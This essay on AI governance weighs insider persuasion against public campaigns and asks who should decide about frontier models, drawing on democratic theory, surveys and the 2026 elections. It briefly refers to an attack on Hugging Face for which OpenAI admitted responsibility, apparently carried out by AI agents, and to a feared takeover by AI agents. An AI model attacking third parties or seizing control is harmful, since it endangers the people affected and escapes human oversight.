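People who join a frontier developer have usually already decided that building such models is acceptable. The Brookings commentary mentions an urge at some companies to hire only "true believers", and employees who change their minds may leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Many who stay accept that the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, for example, has warned of extinction and still works at Anthropic, so another warning would do little to change what he does. A campaigner would have to convince someone like him that he could reduce the risk more by doing something else,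 and Field's survey didn't test that kind of persuasion.

### What moved companies in earlier disputes

Google's employees won the best-known dispute of this kind. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone video under Project Maven. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Employees had leaked information about Maven before they signed the letter, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, so Google faced pressure from the press as well as its staff.

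The victory did much less to change what the military could do. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Google staff also protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contract barred Google from withdrawing its services. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that staff at large AI companies have recently resisted military work less.

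In June 2020, campaigners against police use of facial recognition got three competitors, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, to end or restrict sales of the technology to police. Nonprofits had published research on it, which encouraged employees and investors to object, and that year's protests against police brutality added public pressure. But Clearview AI kept supplying the police, so they still had an alternative.

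Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes over AI, most of them about systems much simpler than frontier models. Four ended within a year. In all four, people had already suffered harm, they could trace it to a particular institution's decision, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. The British government, for example, abandoned an algorithm for setting school-leavers' grades in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause met none of these conditions. It concerned future harm, and a pause threatened the commercial plans of the whole industry.

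The researchers chose their cases for variety, so the study can't show how often campaigns succeed. But the pattern across those cases suggests that the attack on Hugging Face has helped campaigners who want companies to contain their agents, because the harm has happened and OpenAI has admitted responsibility. The attack helps less with a demand to stop training, which would still cost the companies far more.

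Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee change. People in Idaho who challenged the formula for their Medicaid care budgets secured a replacement in 2017, but the state hadn't fully introduced it by 2026.

### Whether public concern becomes law in time

British legislators have been surprisingly willing to sign a statement about superintelligence that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, started approaching them in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Nearly half of the legislators who met with ControlAI and had not already supported the campaign went on to sign.

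The figures come from the campaign and its allies, but the signatures are public and easy to check. About three staff worked on the British campaign for 16 months, so each gained roughly 31 signatures a year. Emails from the public were much less efficient. Supporters sent more than 10,000, which won an estimated five to ten signatures.

Support also became easier to win as it grew. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes slow progress until 40 or 50 legislators had signed. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, who felt safer joining what people they trusted had already endorsed. After one legislator told her that he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do, she learned to suggest a next step early in each meeting.

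The signatures have not yet led to a law. In March 2026, members of three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May, and the government's AI update in September listed no bill on frontier AI. Companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. So ministers may hear very little from campaigners even when many backbenchers share the campaigners' views.

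Public campaigns can win major laws, but they usually take years. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign for a binding climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, 412 members of Parliament signed a motion of support, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch. Google, by contrast, gave up Maven about three months after the public heard of it. A campaign like the Big Ask would be far too slow if the takeover by AI agents that Amodei fears is only months away, but it would have time to work if the important decisions are five years away.

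Campaigners can sometimes avoid this delay by persuading the officials who have the power to act. Charbel argues in *The invisible side of AI governance* that in France a few people in the executive branch matter more to AI policy than hundreds of legislators. He co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, which works mostly through private memos and letters to individual policymakers. The American order against Fable 5 supports his view that the executive branch can move quickly. But officials can lose their jobs at the next election, and campaigners who have spent years winning their trust then have to start again.

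The November 2026 midterms gave Americans a chance to turn their concern about AI into policy. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them in key races. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law.

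Campaign money had less obvious effects. Public First, which favours stricter AI rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, though many were in safe seats. The two groups opposed each other in a New York primary in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was a candidate. He lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

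*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members of Congress now claim a mandate to act against technology companies. Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Congress can investigate companies without the president's approval, but Trump can veto laws until he leaves office in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Voters who object to a data centre near their homes also may not want limits on training. The election therefore probably does more to bring about hearings than a slowdown.

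### Whether one route blocks the other

Insiders and the public have often helped each other. In the Maven dispute, Google's staff needed press coverage that depended on their own leaks. Dario Amodei helps to fund Public First, so one insider's views reached voters across the country. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future. Persuading either man could therefore change more than his own company's policy.

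Confrontational protest can also help more moderate campaigners. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes research finding that Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking roads but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Violence would probably hurt moderate groups instead. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in 2025 after an alleged threat from an activist, two protest groups quickly condemned violence, knowing it could discredit them all.

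Insiders may also make companies look safer than they are. A company can point to its safety researchers while it continues to build more powerful models, which activists call "safetywashing". Charbel sees a similar danger for people who advise governments, since an adviser who never raises an unwelcome subject becomes a sycophant. But he has found that officials may stop listening to someone who arrives with a list of demands and no interest in their problems.

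Employees of AI developers face the most direct conflict between persuading insiders and persuading the public. One employee, replying to the LessWrong forum post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, wrote that a public statement would probably either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. He also disagreed with the policies he would have had to endorse, so he had another reason to stay silent. An employee who does agree takes less risk by speaking out alongside many colleagues, as those who signed July's open letter did, because a company can't easily sideline them all.

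## Who should decide: the arguments and their objections

Campaigners have to lobby the chief executives and ministers who have power now, but whether those people should have it is a separate question, and the answer depends on the decision being made. The public has a strong claim to a say when a developer's choice could endanger people who never use its products, and a much weaker claim over the details of a chatbot. There are good reasons to let only a few organisations hold a dangerous model, but those reasons don't entitle the organisations to decide alone what happens to it.

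### Three decisions, four meanings of "democratising AI"

People who argue about who should decide often have different decisions in mind. Some mean whether to build more capable models at all, which affects everybody if such models could cause a catastrophe or replace most human work. Others mean how a model should behave, such as whether it discusses illegal drugs, which mostly affects its users and the people around them. Others mean who gains from AI, which legislatures already deal with through taxes, labour law and competition policy. The same body doesn't have to make all these decisions. A country could let developers choose how their chatbots behave, tax the profits, and still decide for itself whether anyone in its territory trains a much larger model.

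The phrase "democratising AI" causes similar confusion. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use it for four different goals. The table gives an example of each, and the last column lists who makes the main decision, as inferred from the example.

| Goal | What more people get | Example | Who makes the main decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use | The ability to use AI | Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application | The company that offers it |
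| Wider development | The ability to build or modify AI | BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers built to work in 46 languages | The project's organisers |
| Shared profits | Money that AI earns | The Windfall Clause, a binding promise to donate part of any enormous future profits | The company, when it makes the promise |
| Shared governance | Influence over decisions about AI | A randomly selected assembly of citizens whose decision a company agrees to follow | The assembly |

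The Windfall Clause would apply only if a company's yearly profits exceeded a large share of the world's output, such as 1%. One percent is more than $1 trillion, over fifteen times Anthropic's annual revenue in August 2026, so a company can commit to the clause long before it would have to pay anything.

Seger and colleagues argue that wider use, wider development and shared profits aren't good in themselves. A tool for discovering drugs, for example, mostly helps pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could easily use it to find new toxins. The public might sensibly want only licensed laboratories to run the tool, as long as everyone can get the medicines. In their view, making AI accessible is democratic only if the people it affects would choose that, so shared governance takes precedence over the other goals. They don't expect a fair process to make everyone agree, but they think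 it makes a decision legitimate if people who dislike the result still accept that the process was fair and well considered.

Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 shows why the distinction matters. The company let anyone download and modify the image generator, but kept the decision about releasing it to itself. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Yet Stability AI was also unelected, and it made an irreversible decision on behalf of everyone who might later appear in a fake image.

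### Consent and the people affected

Tristan Harris's complaint about six people deciding for eight billion relies on two premises: everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and decisions about frontier AI affect nearly everyone. If both hold, nearly everyone should have a say in those decisions. Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about democracy, that people with no say in decisions that shape their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control.

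Steven Boykey Sidley makes the popular version of this argument in the Daily Maverick. He writes that companies normally make products, customers decide whether to buy them, and governments step in against measurable harms such as poisons. He thinks this doesn't work for AI because nobody can trace a change in someone's opinions back to a model. He wants to put AI to a vote but admits he has no idea what question should go on the ballot.

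Someone has to decide who may vote, as well as how to word the question. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount that Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available rule for whom to include, but immediately raised doubts about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

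Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, identified a deeper problem. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Suppose a country votes on whether a developer may publish a model's weights. People in Brazil may face new cyberattacks if the answer is yes but not if it is no, so one can't tell whether they are entitled to vote until the vote is over. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible result might affect. In practice, that would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on almost everything.

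This is a serious objection, since no institution could organise such votes, and few people would want one for every change to a chatbot. One reply is that votes can be weighted. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects their interests. Another reply is that people can have a say without voting. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a hearing, union membership, and rules that require decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders. They also suggest a modest use of the principle as an early warning. If a decision seriously harms people who had no influence on it, somebody should investigate, even if the remedy is not a vote.

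Some theorists prefer to give a say only to people whom an authority can force to obey. These are usually a country's residents, which makes elections manageable. But this rule excludes a person in Kenya whose bank fails after an attack that used an AI model built in California, and Harris's complaint is partly on behalf of such people.

Weaker versions of the principle can require too little. If any consultation counts as a say, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public consultations on their models' rules would satisfy it, although the results bound neither company. Being consulted isn't the same as consenting, just as a patient who fills in a questionnaire hasn't agreed to surgery. But if everyone had to consent individually, any one of eight billion people could block a power station or a vaccine. For risks that people can't avoid, consent therefore has to mean a fair collective decision that the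 developer must obey.

The argument also doesn't favour stopping AI as much as its supporters often assume. A decision not to build a model affects patients who would have received a treatment sooner, so they should have a say too.

### Power that nobody can check

A tenant whose landlord can evict him on a whim has to keep the landlord happy, even if the landlord is kind. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that such a person is unfree even if the landlord never evicts him. People are unfree in the same way if a few developers can endanger them or change services they rely on without having to answer to them, however well the developers behave.

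*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay by Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives a small example. Anthropic adopted a policy that could make its model's answers worse, without notice, for users who seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks Anthropic's mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make. The reversal shows that criticism can restrain a company, but users had no right to demand one.

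*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how seriously specialists take the concentration of power. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

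Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an authoritarian government that nobody could remove. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable precautions.

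Assuming no new precautions, the experts rated the severity of "power centralisation" at 3.47 out of 5 on average. This placed it fourth, but the three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm, with a 95% interval of 12% to 25%. With precautions, their estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

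These numbers measure concern better than they predict events. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than other experts, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The category also combined concentrated power with an unfair distribution of benefits, so experts could have given it the same rating even if one feared mass poverty and another feared a dictator. Saeri and colleagues note that the panel disagreed more about power centralisation than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Still, specialists in many fields put the category near the top of a long list, so it is hard to dismiss as a concern that only political philosophers have.

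The panel also rated how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose models and government bodies mostly scored 4 or 5 out of 5, while members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3. But being responsible for dealing with a risk doesn't entitle developers to decide, just as a chemical company's responsibility for preventing leaks doesn't entitle it to choose how many leaks its neighbours must accept.

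A defender of the developers could argue that competition checks their power, because dissatisfied customers can switch. But switching doesn't protect a patient whose hospital shuts down after an attack by a model that neither the patient nor the hospital ever used. A more troubling objection is that a government strong enough to control every developer could abuse that control. The order against Fable 5 cut off users all over the world, none of whom had been asked.

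The best reply is to divide the power. Courts could review a government's orders, evaluators could publish what they find, and several countries could share oversight of the most dangerous models. Pettit's argument therefore supports limits on both officials and companies. It doesn't require a public vote on each model, and a vote could make matters worse if it let the winners do whatever they liked to everyone else.

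### What a varied group knows

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy on the ground that it makes good decisions. She argues that a large and varied group can outperform a smaller group of more able people, because its members think about problems differently and their mistakes tend to cancel out. Frontier developers hire people with similar training and give many of them shares in the company, so these employees may well make similar mistakes.

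Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose the true chance of some accident is 10%. Three engineers guess 12%, 13% and 14%, so their average is 13%, 3 points too high. A more varied group guesses 6%, 13% and 14%. Its members are typically less accurate than the engineers, but their average is 11%, only 1 point too high. In general, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. For the engineers, this is 9.7 − 0.7 = 9, and for the varied group, 13.7 − 12.7 = 1.

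The formula also shows that the argument fails when people make similar mistakes. If a film has convinced the whole public that the accident is likely, three people might guess 20%, 25% and 30%, and their average would be far worse than the engineers'. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters are often ignorant and share the same biases, so their mistakes don't cancel out. The argument also doesn't apply to questions such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, because they have no true answer for an average to approach.

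Landemore's supporters can reply by proposing a different way for the public to take part. Seger and colleagues favour selecting a representative group by lottery and giving it time to question experts. They think such a group is more legitimate than an open consultation, which attracts people who already care about the subject. Meta tried using such groups in a few countries and then on a nearly global scale. The group's conclusions may still depend on who writes its question and chooses its experts, so a company that wants a particular answer shouldn't organise the exercise.

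Outsiders add the most when they know something that developers don't. A nurse can explain how a tired colleague would use a model that recommends doses, but she is unlikely to know whether a planned training run will produce a model that can hack into banks. The argument from varied knowledge therefore supports including outsiders in decisions about how models behave and who gains from them, but it gives less support to a public vote on whether a particular training run is safe.

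### Knowing better and having authority

An essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, disputes the common argument that large technology companies should decide by themselves when to release new AI tools because only they have the necessary knowledge, resources and speed. That argument assumes that developers understand frontier models better than anyone else, and that whoever understands a subject best should make decisions about it.

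David Estlund attacks the second assumption in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbor ought to eat, but she has no authority to order him to eat it. Estlund adds that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. They do in AI, where some prominent researchers fear extinction within a decade and others think the current approach will never match human intelligence. Whoever chose between them couldn't justify the choice simply by appealing to expertise.

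The knowledge of pilots, surgeons and drug regulators is a reason to give them authority, but somebody else gives it to them. An airline hires the pilot, a patient agrees to the operation, and a legislature sets up the regulator and can change its powers. A government could license frontier developers in the same way. Unlike a developer's technical advantage, a licence would come with limits and could be withdrawn.

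The first assumption is also only half true. Suppose a developer correctly calculates that a new model will save 200 lives and has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100, so on average the model saves more people than it kills. Estimating these figures takes great expertise, but knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept the gamble. People may reasonably refuse it because they fear a disaster more than many separate deaths, or because those who would die are not those who would benefit.

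The argument from expertise is a good reason to give anyone who decides about AI sound technical advice. A parliament that banned a harmless method because it misunderstood it would have had the right to decide, but its mistake would still be harmful. The people who understand the models best mostly work for companies that profit from them, so a public authority would need its own experts.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands

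Sharing access can be dangerous even if sharing decisions is fair. Suppose each organisation that holds a dangerous model has a 2% chance each year of losing it to thieves, independently of the others. If five organisations hold it, the chance that at least one loses it in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If a hundred hold it, the chance is about 87%. A few holders can also agree on precautions more easily than a hundred can.

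Honest mistakes add to the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that if any one of many actors can release something, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each developer that holds the model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that someone releases it is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

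Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he thinks concentrating it in a few companies is itself a danger. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes in the open. If five companies hold the most powerful models and all overlook the same flaw, no outsider can find it. Limiting the models to a few companies also doesn't stop one of them from using its model to gain power over everyone else, and it leaves fewer rivals who could resist.

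His comparison with aviation partly works against him. Investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them, but this doesn't mean that anyone may fly a plane. Developers could likewise be required to report failures and open their systems to independent researchers without giving everybody the model. Seger and colleagues point out that democracies already restrict dangerous drugs, nuclear weapons and certain laboratories. The danger of theft is a reason to limit how many organisations hold a model, but a legislature or a regulator could choose those organisations and set the terms.

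Secrecy also tends to be temporary. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. When Google withheld the code for a method of imitating particular subjects and styles in images, one person reproduced it in 11 days. A frontier model is much harder to copy, but open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access to a capability therefore gives others time to prepare their defences, and a developer that withholds a model without helping anyone prepare wastes much of that time.

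### Markets and elected governments

On *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. A column in Townhall argues that AI leaders shouldn't be elected, because customers already steer AI by rewarding useful products, elected governments regulate its effects, and people who voted on each invention would be too fearful to allow much progress. The column adds that voters should choose who holds power and how far it reaches, but can't foresee which technologies will turn out well.

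Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) makes a more careful case against involving more people directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI governance has no special need for this kind of democratic legitimacy, and that new forums would duplicate existing institutions and take a great deal of time and money. An assembly of 150 people that meets for 12 days takes up 1,800 days of their time, and a large developer makes important decisions every week. He also worries that a public forum can overlook or mistreat people just as a company can. He favors making the public bodies that already carry out policy more democratic, not leaving companies alone.

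The part of this argument about markets is weak. A business that spends $10 million a year on AI has over 40,000 times as much buying power as someone with a $20 monthly subscription. People who buy nothing have no buying power, although they may lose their jobs to a model or be attacked by someone using one. Customers also choose between finished products, so ChatGPT subscribers can't use their subscriptions to object to OpenAI's next training run without giving up the service they pay for.

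Voters do not always reject new technology either. In 1998 Swiss voters turned down strict limits on genetic engineering by about two to one. In 2005 they approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times. Whether or not the ban was a mistake, voters distinguished between laboratory research and a particular use. But the extensions show that a temporary ban can last far longer than voters approved.

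Elected governments are a much better answer than markets. They can hire experts, compare AI with other priorities and punish a company that disobeys, which a citizens' assembly can't do alone. Seger and colleagues agree that using existing institutions avoids duplication, but add that these institutions get caught up in old political disputes and have no authority beyond national borders. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, however plausible they seem at first.

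Himmelreich's argument about duplication also depends on whether existing institutions are making decisions about AI. If a legislature has debated large training runs and chosen to allow them, a separate vote would add little. But the US Congress has not decided either way, which leaves the decision to companies by default, so one can't say that the public has already decided through its representatives. The obvious remedy is for Congress to take up the question, and a referendum on every model would be a poor substitute.

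### What four people propose

Company leaders and their critics all say that ordinary people should shape the future of AI, but they would give the public very different powers. Sam Altman said on a podcast that people should "deeply control the future", according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. He expects society and AI models to develop together and predicts a boom in small businesses as more people use AI. He also criticised those who would give up a lot of liberty for safety.

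This is mainly a proposal for wider use. Altman has also written that he wants the governance of artificial general intelligence to be "widely and fairly shared", but the podcast remarks include no way for the public to overrule OpenAI. TechRadar also says he doesn't think governments should regulate AI. That is hard to reconcile with his support for slowing frontier AI development, since a slowdown would probably need government help. OpenAI earns more when more people use its models, so wider use serves its interests whether or not it gives people control.

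Amodei does want governments to have power over developers. CBS News asked him in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He replied that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, and suggested oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments. He said this would take years. His worry about a single government is reasonable, but the delay would leave him in charge of Anthropic. Some of the rules he supports could also burden newcomers more than established companies.

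Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind Obsolete, finds that timetable unacceptable because Amodei has also said that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Lovely thinks a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such a technology at all, perhaps through a citizens' assembly or a referendum. He concludes that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate role under any group of governments. Amodei did not say this, but he did avoid promising to hand over the company.

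Lovely is right that choosing a model's rules is a much smaller decision than choosing whether to build it. But he hasn't shown that no public would vote to build AI that replaces its labour, as he claims. In YouGov's poll for Anthropic, only 27% included slowing development among their three preferred ways to make AI serve humanity. Anyone who wants the public to decide has to accept that it might decide to go ahead. Lovely is promoting a book against the project, which gives him a reason to present the choice starkly but doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

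Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it with the early internet, whose designers chose open standards that anyone could build on. He doesn't expect the commons to have as much money as the largest developers, but thinks the shortage might lead researchers to methods those developers had overlooked.

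A commons would let more people develop AI and study its dangers. It could also improve public decisions, because governments could consult experts who don't depend on a frontier developer. But Konwinski doesn't explain who would decide which research is too dangerous to publish, and a committee of university scientists wouldn't automatically have the public's consent. He also helped found the AI search company Perplexity, which builds on other companies' models, and the Laude Institute, which funds computer science research. Both could gain from cheaper and more open access to frontier AI.

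### A dangerous model that the public wants

These arguments conflict when the public wants a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Suppose the model fixes software flaws far better than anything on sale, but could also help attackers break into hospitals and power companies. The developer keeps it private. In a careful poll, 70% of the country's adults say they understand the danger and want the model released anyway, because it would protect their computers and help their businesses.

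The majority can more easily accept the risk for themselves than for others. Imagine 100 people, of whom 70 would gain a little from release and 30 depend on hospitals that attackers could shut down. If the decision matters three times as much to each of the 30, weighting votes as Angell and Huseby propose gives 90 against release and 70 in favour. If it matters only twice as much, release wins by 70 to 60. So the result depends on the weights, and someone has to set them. People in other countries would face the attacks too, and the poll didn't include them.

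The developer also needs less authority to withhold the model than to release it. A locksmith who refuses to publish a master key isn't giving anyone orders, so Estlund's question about what makes him boss has little force. If he publishes it, he exposes every house in town to burglars. The developer can also reverse a decision to withhold, by releasing the model next month if it turns out to be safe, but it can never take back published weights.

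This defence becomes much weaker if the developer keeps the model to itself but continues to use it. The developer could learn the weaknesses of everyone else's systems and build its next model faster, while the public faced the risk of theft without getting any of the protection. A company might also exaggerate a danger because it lacks the chips to serve many customers or wants to look responsible. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos, most people largely had to trust the reasons the companies gave.

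The developer should therefore be free to withhold the model at first without anyone's permission, but shouldn't make the final decision about who gets access. It should tell a public authority what the model can do, let independent evaluators check, and justify any internal use of the model. The authority could then decide within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, who else should get access. Hospitals, power companies and the makers of widely used software could use the model to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. That would provide much of the protection the majority wanted without giving everyone the means to attack.

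It is harder to say what should happen if the authority follows the majority and orders the developer to publish the weights. Seger and colleagues give democratic governance precedence over other goals, which seems to imply that the developer should obey. But they count constitutional protection for individuals and minorities among the democratic processes, so majority support may not be enough. An order to publish would expose people who oppose it, and foreigners who had no vote, to a danger that nobody could later remove. The authority should be able to require supervised access, but it should be able to require publication only if it has also heard from the people abroad who would share the risk.

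No American authority has clear powers of this kind. The developer would have to make the first decision alone. It should choose a course that a better-qualified body could later reverse.
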